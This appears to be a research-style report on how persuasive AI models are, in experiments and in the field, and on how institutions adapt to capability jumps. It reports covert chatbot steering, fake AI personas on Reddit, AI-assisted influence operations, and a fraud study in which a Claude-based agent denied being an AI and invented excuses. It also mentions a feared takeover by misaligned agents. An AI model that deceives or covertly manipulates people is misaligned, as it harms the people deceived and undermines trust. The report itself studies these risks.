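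This result helps both sides. A rival with a weaker model could make up for it by training the model to persuade, if the rival had enough conversations in which people rated their views before and after. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the 2026 experiments, does not share most of the transcripts, partly because people could use them for such training. A company with a popular chatbot could collect such data itself.

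Chen and colleagues compared models from four leading companies in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. The topics were raising the minimum wage and letting illegal immigrants pay lower tuition at state colleges. They measured the share of people who moved to the chatbot's side, so the figures are not comparable with points on a 100-point scale. In the first experiment, AI increased support for the tuition policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for a video by a human advocate. The second, in November 2025, tested newer models with instructions either simply to persuade or to persuade with information.

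| Model | Plain instruction | Information instruction | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

Claude was the most persuasive overall and Grok the least, as in the first experiment. Changing the instruction shifted GPT-5's effect by 9 percentage points, more than the 7-point gap between the best and worst models. When each was given its better instruction, GPT-5 and Claude were equally persuasive. A holder that gives its model poor instructions could therefore lose its entire advantage, and a rival could gain several points by testing a few instructions. The averages for all topics also have wide margins of error, so small differences between models are not reliable.

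Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models much more persuasive. Their two experiments offer some support for this, since both included Grok 4 and other models can be compared with it. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4 was 3 percentage points ahead of Grok 4 in August 2025, and its successor was 6 points ahead in November. GPT-4.1 was 1 point behind Grok 4, and GPT-5 was 4 points ahead. The resulting gains, 3 points for Claude and 5 for GPT, have standard errors of about 2.5 points, and the first experiment only tested arguments against raising the wage. The results suggest that a newer generation of models can be noticeably more persuasive, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from general ability.

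### Whether greater ability would overcome the limits

If persuasion depends on the number of claims, how much people are willing to read soon limits what a stronger model can gain. In the 2026 experiments, going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. At that rate, a model would need 74 claims per conversation to gain another 2.6 points. The AI already wrote around 1,900 words in a typical conversation, which takes about eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute, and few people would want to read twice as much.

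A better model might instead choose better claims. If long lists work because one item happens to suit the listener, a model that could identify that item at the start would need only a few sentences. This could be especially useful with a commissioner who reads one page and has no time for a 14-minute chat. But if people take a long list as a sign of a strong case, better selection would add little, and the effect of long lists might weaken as people grow used to long answers from AI.

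So far, AI has gained little from fitting its arguments to the listener. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving models personal information, such as a participant's age, politics and reasons for their view, added only 0.4 points on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They found no clear benefit from interaction either, whereas Hackenburg's larger study found conversations at least 40 percent more persuasive than written messages. But a holder could learn much more about an individual official from years of speeches, votes and interviews than a short list of personal details provides.

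### Conditions outside the experiments

The participants were paid volunteers, and the researchers removed people who did not engage with the task. In the 2025 study, participants could leave after two exchanges but continued for seven on average. Outside a survey, a voter can close the window when a chatbot starts talking about licensing rules. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people a message reaches varies far more than its effect on each of them. A company with hundreds of millions of users may therefore gain more influence from the size of its audience than from having a better model than its rivals.

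Participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and they might have been less guarded if its purpose had been hidden. Having a chatbot slip arguments into unrelated conversations over eight weeks would be a different test, as would requiring it to disclose its aim. The human persuaders in the 2026 experiments were strangers to the people they talked to. An adviser who has worked with a minister for ten years might persuade that minister much more effectively than a champion debater could in 15 minutes.

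Each conversation also had only one persuader. In a real dispute over the licensing bill, consumer groups and rival companies would use AI too. If both sides reached the same voters, their effects would largely cancel out, and the holder would gain only from the difference between the models, which may be a point or two. It could gain more from voters its opponents did not reach.

The leading companies have built stronger models since the 2026 conversations ended in May. The results can be projected onto those models only if they persuade in the same way, just somewhat better. A much stronger model might instead spend weeks studying one commissioner, find the adviser the commissioner trusts most, and prepare an argument for that adviser to make. An experiment in which strangers chat for 14 minutes cannot measure how well this would work.

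## Field evidence on covert and large-scale persuasion

Evidence on how much of AI's persuasive effect remains outside survey experiments comes from long-running field experiments, the 2026 American elections and influence operations that AI companies have caught.

### A chatbot with a hidden aim

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups and followed them for two months. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

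Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as far. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert arguments produced a shift of 1 percentage point and the open conversation a shift of 21. The covert effect may be due to chance. If the three groups were equally large and the analysis did not adjust for earlier views, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.12 standard deviations, which includes zero.

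Covertness probably weakened persuasion so much for two reasons. First, the chatbot had to wait for the user to raise the topic. Between 8 and 40 percent of American adults have used AI for information about elections, depending on how pollsters ask, according to CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), and any single economic policy presumably comes up less often. Second, a hidden aim limits how hard a chatbot can push, because someone who asks for help with a tax form will notice if the chatbot responds with many arguments about tariffs.

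The first reason could explain the whole difference. If one user in ten raised the policy, and those users moved as far as people in the open conversation, the average shift across all users would be 0.036 standard deviations, almost exactly the observed figure. But the average would be the same if everyone raised the policy and the milder arguments had a tenth of the open conversation's effect. A holder with a stronger model might write better mild arguments, or steer conversations towards its topic without seeming to, but it would have more trouble making people curious about AI licensing.

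Covert steering seems to work much better when people ask a chatbot to help them decide. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book using either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot. Participants did not know that a fifth of the books were sponsored. The chatbot's persuasion nearly tripled how often people picked a sponsored book. These people had asked for advice and probably had no firm opinion about most of the books. A ministry that asks a model to compare three suppliers may be more like them than like a voter who already has a view on trade.

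Velez and colleagues tested persuasion on one policy, arguing against what participants already believed. It may be easier to shape opinion on a question people have never considered. Eight weeks is also short compared with the years someone may use the same chatbot, and a user who comes to depend on it might give its opinions more weight. The experiment could not show what would happen if a popular chatbot leaned the same way for everybody and users repeated its arguments to one another.

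Such a lean might not stay secret, because outsiders can test a public chatbot. Just before the November elections, researchers at Princeton had 160 ChatGPT users ask it the same election questions twice with its memory of their earlier chats switched on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated each answer on a seven-point scale from pro-Democratic to pro-Republican. With memory on, answers leaned towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point. The lean came from what the answers emphasised, and only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright. No individual user could have noticed such a small difference, but the researchers found it by comparing the answers. This method would miss a slant present in both settings, so an auditor looking for a company's hidden agenda would have to compare its chatbot with other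 companies' chatbots or with an earlier version.

### Four months of false identities on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested deceptive AI accounts on Reddit users without their knowledge. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the accounts posted 1,532 comments, nearly all on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change their mind. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), the system wrote sixteen possible replies to each post, had a language model choose the best in a tournament, and published the winner after a random delay. Some replies used the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which other models had guessed from old posts.

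Jaidka and Ahmed used an AI model to label the tactics in every comment. In 43 percent of the comments, the account claimed an identity, such as a profession or a personal history. About 65 percent appealed to first-hand experience, which the accounts could not have had, and 75 percent cited outside sources. Earlier studies of human comments on the forum had found that most made no claim to authority. The AI comments therefore had a recognisable pattern as a group, but a member who read only one had nothing to compare it with. Each account also posted fewer than three comments a week on average, which made the pattern harder to notice.

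The forum learned of the experiment because the researchers disclosed it to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after they had finished posting. The moderators told members 40 days later. The objections came too late to stop the deception, although people often call the experiment "discontinued". Afterward, Reddit banned the accounts, the draft paper stopped circulating, and the lead researcher received a formal warning. A company using the same method during a six-month lead would have no reason to disclose it after four months.

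It is much harder to say how many minds the accounts changed. Members award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view, and publicly reported totals ran from 6 to 12 per account. But people who post on this forum have asked for counterarguments, so they may be easier to persuade than most. A delta also records what someone said in public at the time, which may differ from what they believed a month later. The released comments are not labeled by which of three versions of the system wrote them, so outsiders can't check whether the personal tailoring helped. Members also asked how the researchers knew that the persuaded accounts belonged to people and not to other bots.

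### From contacts to changed minds

Campaigns spent far more on advertisements made with AI in the 2026 midterms than in any earlier American election. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found close to 300 such advertisements, and that sponsors spent over $187 million promoting them, compared with about $50,000 in 2024. According to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms as Fake 'Death to America'* (2026), Republican sponsors accounted for 88 percent of the spending up to 11 October; the Republicans went on to lose heavily.

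These figures are a poor measure of persuasive AI because they cover the cost of promoting the advertisements, and AI mainly contributed pictures, such as a fabricated scene of a Senate candidate laughing at a card that read "Celebrate 9/11". In some advertisements it only improved how the images looked. The count is also incomplete. Many advertisements carried no AI label, so the project relied on press coverage and on students trained to spot AI, according to Salon's *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026).

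Text-message chatbots are closer to the persuasion experiments, since they hold real conversations. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used one that told voters at the start what it was. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, his campaign sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people, or 1.7 percent, had a conversation with the chatbot. Vector Political, a consulting firm, sent over 3 million texts and got more than 35,000 conversations, about 1.2 per hundred texts. Vector also said 10 to 20 percent of people who reply stay for at least an hour, so a few voters spent far longer with its chatbots than volunteers spent with the AI in experiments.

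The effect of such a campaign on the average voter it contacts is

average shift = share who respond × shift among those who respond.

A response rate of 1.7 percent and the 13-point shift that Hackenburg and colleagues measured in their 2026 experiments give an average shift of 0.017 × 13 = 0.22 points on a 100-point scale. If 14 percent of the effect remains after ten months, the average shift falls to about 0.03 points. The real figure could be higher or lower. People who answer a campaign's text may already agree with the campaign, and the 13 points came from questions about policies, where people's views are easier to change than their views of candidates.

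The effect on votes is just as small. In the earlier example, the losing candidate was 20,000 votes behind in an election with a million voters. Texting the whole electorate would produce 17,000 conversations. If each raised the chance of a vote for the candidate by 2.1 percentage points, as conversations with the pro-Harris chatbot did, the campaign would gain about 360 votes.

A better model adds very little by this route. If the holder's lead makes its model 1.6 points more persuasive, the average shift rises by less than 0.03 points, while doubling the response rate would raise it by 0.22 points. The holder would gain more by using its model to improve the first line of the text message, or by paying for more attention. It might also benefit from the information the chatbot collects. Parsi's campaign received every conversation with a score for how closely the voter agreed with him, and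 Parsi then phoned people who strongly disagreed.

A company whose chatbot people use every day already has an audience. The covert effect in the eight-week experiment is an average over everyone who used the modified chatbot, including people who never mentioned the policy. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, the covert effect of 0.034 standard deviations is about 1 point, more than four times the shift from the text campaign. If all million voters in the example used the covert chatbot, a shift of 1 percentage point would change 10,000 answers about the policy. No company has an entire electorate to itself, and people who change a survey answer don't necessarily change their vote. Still, an effect that looks negligible in an experiment could matter for a company with a very large audience, if the effect is real and nobody notices the slant.

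### Influence operations that companies have caught

OpenAI regularly reports on covert political campaigns it finds among ChatGPT users. It rates their impact from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign's material spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it. The Decoder noted that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report, in 2024, rose above category 2. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts. In June 2026 OpenAI banned two operations linked to China, which had used ChatGPT for cartoons and comments about data centres and tariffs. They joined arguments Americans were already having and seemed to have little or no effect, according to HNGN's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to inflame U.S. tech debates, OpenAI says* (2026).

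Two operations that OpenAI described in October 2026 were more successful. A Russian one ran a fictitious think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center, whose local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that OpenAI put it in category 5, the first operation it had disrupted at that level, because it had probably led politicians in several countries to comment publicly.

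The operators also posed as a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold activities about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles condemn because his movement killed Polish civilians. Polish media covered an event at one school. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then proposed barring people who openly support Bandera from entering Poland, according to Mediafax's *Dezinformare cu ajutorul ChatGPT*, a Romanian news report.

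The other operation, from Iran, invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen news outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. It also wrote comments for social media. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* gives ratings of category 4 for the articles and category 2 for the comments. The same operators, using the same AI, did much better with articles that editors accepted than with comments they posted themselves.

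AI accounts for only part of these results. Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* quotes OpenAI as saying that the Russian operators used AI mainly to write internal reports. The think tank's human staff seem to have produced most of its original content, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The operators' reports are also unreliable evidence of success, because the operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could falsely take credit for.

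OpenAI could investigate these operations because the operators were its customers and it could read what they had written with ChatGPT. A holder that runs its own model leaves no such records with another company. If the laboratory with the licensing bill uses its own model to invent five hundred constituents, outsiders will have to detect them from other traces. For example, one of the Iranian operation's "American" writers had an Instagram account whose settings showed that it was based in Iran. A holder with a good model could probably avoid such mistakes.

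### Whether real influence is as small as it looks

Several writers conclude that AI persuasion matters little outside experiments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that it is easy to be persuasive, harder to get someone's attention, and harder still to change a settled view. He cites an estimate from Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, that reaching and convincing a voter costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with AI and $100 with traditional methods. The saving is useful, but any campaign can make it with a public model.

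Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* and finds no sign of effective AI persuasion in real politics. He cites the low response to text messages, the failure of foreign operations and the election results. If AI messages had changed many minds late in the campaign, the Republicans, who paid for most of the AI advertisements, should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

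His evidence on foreign operations is out of date, because it relies on OpenAI's 2024 report and leaves out the two operations from October 2026. Those operations show that covert campaigns using AI tools can reach editors and politicians, though not that AI is a powerful persuader. Detected operations are also a biased sample, but they aren't all failures, since OpenAI caught the most successful operation in its reports. The larger gap in the record is probably operations that run on models whose owners aren't looking for them or are themselves responsible for them.

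Election results are a poor way to detect effects this small, because polls miss for many other reasons, such as unexpected turnout. If these errors have a standard deviation of four points per race, an analyst would need about 1,600 independent races to detect an AI effect of 0.2 points, and 64 to detect an effect of 1 point. (The error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of races, and 4/√1600 = 0.1, half the effect.) Polling errors in a single year also tend to have common causes, so the races are not fully independent. If AI changed opinions early in the campaign, the polls would already have included that change. The results are good evidence against a ten-point swing towards the party that used more AI, but they can't rule out a swing of half a point.

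Election results may also be the wrong measure of harm, because they cannot show a slow loss of trust in institutions. Saifuddin Ahmed, who co-wrote the analysis of the Reddit comments, told CNA that this loss was the bigger threat.

Simon's point about attention is the most convincing part of the case, and it applies to secret models as well as public ones. It is weaker when the model's holder owns a popular chatbot, or when the targets are officials, who have to read at least some of what they are sent.

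### Deceiving a few people who decide

The two operations from October 2026 succeeded by deceiving a small number of people. Editors accepted articles from journalists who did not exist, schools followed instructions from a false authority, and researchers took jobs at a false think tank. According to Mediafax, OpenAI found that operations had more impact when they placed false material in established media than when they spread it through fake accounts. A text campaign with a 1.7 percent response rate needs about 59 contacts to start one conversation, whereas someone who wants to deceive one commissioner needs only that person's reply and can spend weeks trying to get it.

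Research on fraud suggests that AI can be good at this kind of patient work. El Destape's *El lado oscuro de la IA*, an Argentine news report, describes an experiment by researchers at four universities. After interviewing 145 former scammers, the researchers had an AI agent built on Claude compete with an experienced human scammer. For a week, both exchanged messages with 22 people who believed they were in a study of online friendship. Both then asked these people to install an app, as a stand-in for a request that could lead to real fraud.

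About 46 percent agreed to the AI's request and 18 percent to the human's. People sent 80 percent of their messages to the AI and rated it more trustworthy. Only one of the 22 realised during the week that they were talking to a machine. The agent never admitted to being an AI, even when asked directly, and made up stories to explain its mistakes. Anthropic replied that the study used a version of Claude from early 2025, and that Claude Opus 5 responds appropriately in 97 percent of simulated scam conversations. Such safeguards limit customers more than they limit the company that trains the model, which could remove them from an internal version.

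With 22 people, the difference is roughly ten against four, and much of it could be luck. The participants expected to make friends online, and they seemed to have nothing to lose by installing an app. A commissioner's office would be harder to deceive. Staff may look up a new contact, ask for a meeting in person or phone the organisation that supposedly sent a letter. Several people are also likely to read an unusual request, and each additional reader increases the chance of exposure.

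Fraud is also easier than lasting political influence. A fraudster needs the victim to make only one mistake and can disappear once the money has moved, but the laboratory needs the commission's decision to stand. If a forged safety report changes a commissioner's vote and a journalist later exposes the forgery, the commission can vote again. Deception is most promising when the decision takes effect quickly and is hard to reverse, as with the sale of a public asset or the destruction of records.

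The evidence that AI-aided deception of a few people can produce lasting political influence is therefore very thin. The most concrete political result of the October operations was one politician's proposal, not a law. Middle East Monitor, one of the outlets that had published the invented journalists, removed their pages after the exposure. The fraud experiment lasted a week and involved no officials. However, successful cases might never become public. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told CNA that people who have been targeted have an incentive not to publicise it. An official who acted on a forgery has more reason than most to keep quiet.

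## Evidence on how people and institutions adapt to sudden jumps

Several experiments published in 2026 tested whether a short warning makes people harder for a chatbot to persuade. Participants in chatbot persuasion experiments usually get no advice on how to treat the chatbot. If a warning made people much harder to influence, the holder of a stronger model would gain less from using it, and the public could prepare before anyone outside knew the model existed.

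### Disclosing what a chatbot is for

Since 2 August 2026, European Union law has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. In the week before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether this knowledge protects people from persuasion (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). They had 1,500 British adults chat with GPT-5.6 Terra, which argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. They used 60 policies on which a chatbot had been fairly persuasive in an earlier study.

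The chatbot had the same instructions for everyone, but each group received different information about it. One group saw no label, and a second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. A third saw the same label and also read the chatbot's instructions beforehand, including the position it would argue for, the method it would use and an order to conceal its goal.

The label made no detectable difference. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without it and by 13.1 points with it. Of the people who saw only the label, 98 percent remembered it. But at least 98 percent of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, so the label gave them no new information. The instructions did give people new information, and the shift was only 6.3 points in the group that read them.

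People who read the instructions also found the campaign's methods less acceptable than people who saw only the label did, and they favoured stronger penalties for the campaign. They rated the conversation as more manipulative and reported more counterarguments, but they were not noticeably angrier.

This effect is large compared with what a technical lead seems to add. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with about 1.6 more points of persuasion in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, whereas reading the instructions removed almost 7. Requiring a campaign to disclose its chatbot's instructions might therefore limit its influence more than taking away its better model.

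But the campaign itself writes the disclosure, so the laboratory with the licensing bill could state a harmless purpose and leave outsiders to prove otherwise. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. The effect may also fade as people get used to the notices. Some of the reaction may have come from learning that the chatbot was instructed to hide its goal, an instruction an honest campaign would have no reason to give.

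### Why some warnings work and others fail

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that warning people about a chatbot's political bias made it less persuasive. In conversations with 2,144 Americans, GPT-4.1 tried to change each person's mind about an economic claim they believed but most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. It was instructed to stay truthful. Without a warning, agreement with the claim fell by 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. The strongest warning described ChatGPT's training data as skewed towards the opposing party and included a picture of OpenAI's Sam Altman beside one of that party's leaders. With that warning, agreement fell by 0.86, or 28 percent less.

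The warning had a larger effect on complete changes of mind. Among people who had firmly believed the claim, 34 percent of those who saw no warning gave it up, compared with 22 percent of those who saw the strongest one. A milder notice, which mentioned bias without saying which party the bias favoured, had a smaller effect than the partisan warnings.

The chatbot in this experiment was defending the expert consensus, so the warning left more people with a mistaken belief. Warnings can make honest persuasion less effective as well as manipulation. Someone who wants voters to ignore a chatbot can call it biased whether or not it is.

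In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning that could be used with any chatbot. It explained in a few sentences that developers or users can instruct AI to persuade, and that AI may then present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced belief change by 48 percent. Adding which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant difference. People's general trust in AI did not fall significantly, whereas it fell slightly after DiGiuseppe and Robison's partisan warning.

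The 48 percent figure averages the percentage reductions in 32 separate comparisons. The average reduction was 2.1 points, and people who saw no warning moved by an average of 8.4 points, which suggests a reduction of about a quarter. The two calculations weight the experiments differently. Some of the 8.4 points may not be persuasion, because the chatbot argued against people's existing views, and people who give extreme answers tend to give milder ones when asked again. A warning could not remove that part of the movement, so the reduction in actual persuasion may be larger than a quarter.

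Warnings had no such effect in an experiment on writing with AI. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes how Mor Naaman of Cornell University and his colleagues asked more than 2,500 people to write short essays on questions such as the death penalty. Some used an AI that suggested how to continue their sentences and favoured one side. Their views moved towards that side by almost half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 (about 12 points out of 100). Even people who accepted none of the suggestions moved, and roughly three-quarters of those who got suggestions considered them reasonable and balanced. Telling people before or after the task that the AI was biased did not reduce the shift, according to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*.

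| Experiment | What the AI did | What the warning covered | Change in the AI's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Argued for a policy in a chat | That it was an AI | None detected |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Argued for a policy in a chat | Its goal and instructions as well | About 50% smaller |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Corrected an economic belief in a chat | Bias towards the other party | 28% smaller |
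| Orchinik and Rand | Argued against the person's view in a chat | That AI can have instructions to persuade | 48% smaller |
| Naaman and colleagues | Suggested words for an essay | That the AI was biased | None detected |

The wording of the warnings does not explain this pattern well. Naaman's team explicitly warned people about bias and the warning had no effect, while Orchinik and Rand's very general warning worked about as well as their specific one.

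A better explanation may be that a chat gives people someone to argue with. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's transcripts, people who had seen the strongest warning wrote more and argued more. Someone who accepts a writing assistant's help with a sentence has no opponent and is concentrating on the essay. One of the three classification experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* fits this explanation. A general warning did not stop people from following wrong advice while the AI was helping, but it made them less likely to repeat its errors later, when they worked alone. A proper test would have to use the same warning and topic with both a chatbot and a writing assistant.

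If the explanation is right, warnings protect people best against a chatbot that openly argues a case. They would help much less if the laboratory's model helped ministry staff write their reports and favoured certain phrases about licensing. The model might keep influencing staff even after a newspaper exposed the bias, as long as they kept using it. Participants in the chat experiments received all their warnings before the conversation, so the experiments don't show whether people change their minds back when exposure comes afterwards.

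### Small steps and large ones

An organisation may need years to change its rules, though a person can read a warning in a minute. The European requirement to label chatbots became law in 2024 and took effect two years later, when people already recognised chatbots without a label. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

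One reason AI companies give for releasing models gradually is that institutions adapt slowly. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. The company calls this approach *iterative deployment*. It had already tried a version of this approach in 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, and watched for misuse between releases.

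*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability at a given level of use. For instance, a bank that stops accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity reduces the damage voice cloning can do, even if the cloning software remains as good and as widely used as before. Adaptation is a cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response and carries it out. Society's *resilience* is its capacity to keep repeating this cycle.

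Gradual release gives society more chances to practise the cycle, but nobody can yet say how large a step a given country could absorb. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a way to measure this. Researchers would first define an outcome, such as resilience to a particular kind of shock, and the capacities thought to influence it, then design measures of those capacities.

The size of the steps depends on how often companies release models. Suppose capability, measured by time horizon, doubles every 3.6 months, and the best public model succeeds at ten-hour tasks half the time. If the leading company releases a new model every three months, each release multiplies the horizon by 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8, raising it to 18 hours, then 32, then 57. If the company instead waits nine months, the public sees a single step from 10 to 57 hours, a factor of 2^(9/3.6), or about 5.7.

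Suppose a safety agency needs four months after each release to write suitable rules, and no other model comes out after the ninth month. The table gives the ratio of the best public model's horizon to the horizon for which the agency has rules.

| Months | Release every three months | One release after nine months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 to 6 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 6 to 7 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 7 to 9 | 1.8 | 1 |
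| 9 to 10 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| 10 to 13 | 1.8 | 5.7 |
| After 13 | 1 | 1 |

With gradual release, the agency is behind for ten months but never by more than a factor of 3.2, whereas a single release leaves it behind for only four months, but by a factor of 5.7 the whole time. The gap measured in doublings and added up over time is the same under both schedules, because each doubling goes without suitable rules for four months either way.

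The case for gradual release therefore needs a further premise, and two are plausible. The first is that one large gap does more harm than several small ones. A court can handle 80 percent more filings by hiring temporary staff and working late, but it may stop functioning if filings rise to nearly six times their usual number. The second is that practice helps, so an agency that has written rules for the first model needs less than four months for the next. But if organisations change as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor think, they may not respond in time under either schedule.

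Gradual release also reduces the company's largest lead over the public. Just before the single release, the company's staff have a model with 5.7 times the horizon of anything the public can use. With a release every three months, this ratio never gets above 1.8.

### Holding a model back for defenders

In the single-release example, the agency begins work only when the model comes out. If the company gives it access in the fifth month, the agency's rules will be ready by the ninth, and the public will never be without suitable rules. This is the main argument for withholding a model instead of keeping it undisclosed.

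In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, explains why such a delay can only be temporary. She considers it unrealistic and potentially authoritarian to argue, as many do, that governments must keep the most capable models from terrorists because AI will eventually help them attack infrastructure or make biological weapons. She recommends making good use of what she calls the *adaptation buffer*, which The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* describes as the time between the first demonstration of a capability, usually at high cost, and the point when it becomes widely available.

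Permanent restriction would also take great effort. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. That effort was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb requires enriched uranium, whereas a trained model is a file that people can copy.

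The buffer lasts until a rival releases a similar model, usually within months, so the holder does not decide its length. Defenders benefit only from what they can finish in that time. A software company can repair a known flaw in a few weeks, but a water utility that has to replace its control equipment will probably need years.

### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, is the clearest test so far of whether withholding a model helps defenders. Defenders had to find flaws, report them to the software's maintainers and get them fixed.

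The model had already found thousands of flaws by the time Anthropic announced it in April, but repairs were much slower. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. About 4 percent of the total were therefore marked as fixed. If all 217 repairs took place in the seven months after the announcement, fixing the rest at the same rate would take about 13 years.

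The ledger may make the programme look worse than it was. Maintainers may have repaired some flaws without anyone updating the ledger, and a single repair in a popular browser can protect hundreds of millions of people. Large companies can also repair many flaws. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program, however, cannot suddenly hire more engineers.

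People recorded more than 100,000 software flaws across the industry in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that the share exploited by attackers stayed near 1.4 percent. The number of exploited flaws therefore also about doubled, from fewer than 700 to roughly 1,400.

Nobody knows what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. Attackers might have exploited many more flaws, or public alarm might have led software companies to hire more people to fix them. The effect of withholding the model is also hard to separate from that of competition, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level in tests within weeks. Early access did give defenders a long list of flaws, much faster than they could fix them. That list is now dangerous, because an intruder who stole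 the unpublished reports would learn about thousands of flaws that can still be exploited. More people to fix flaws would probably have helped more than a better model for finding them.

### Two years of rising submissions

The preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before formal review, had to adapt to AI that was publicly available all along. It received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and its moderators saw more papers with little content. On 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), called the limit a stopgap.

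Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) that submissions rose to 42,152 in October, a record at the time. Doubling in two years means average growth of about 2.9 percent a month, which would have produced about 41,500 submissions. The actual number was slightly higher, so the cap had no obvious effect on the total in its first month. Most scientists probably never submitted more than two papers a month anyway, and co-authors can take turns submitting.

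The case gives limited support to the argument for gradual release. The server's managers could see the problem grow, and they responded with a rule that they can revise. But two years of visible growth did not lead to an early or obviously effective response. The cap's effect is hard to judge because there is no version of arXiv without a cap to compare against, and October may be a busy month anyway. Total submissions are also a poor measure of success if the aim was to reduce thin papers, because the cap may have improved the average quality of submissions without reducing their number.

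### Slowing the growth of capability

Another option is to slow the growth of AI capability itself, so that each release is a smaller step. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the break-in at Hugging Face. He thought that in 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents that was more capable but no better aligned with its developers' wishes might be able to take over the entire internet. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to make them safer. It would also give society more time to debate how to use the technology.

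His plan has three steps, which can overlap:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the same kind of continuous access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
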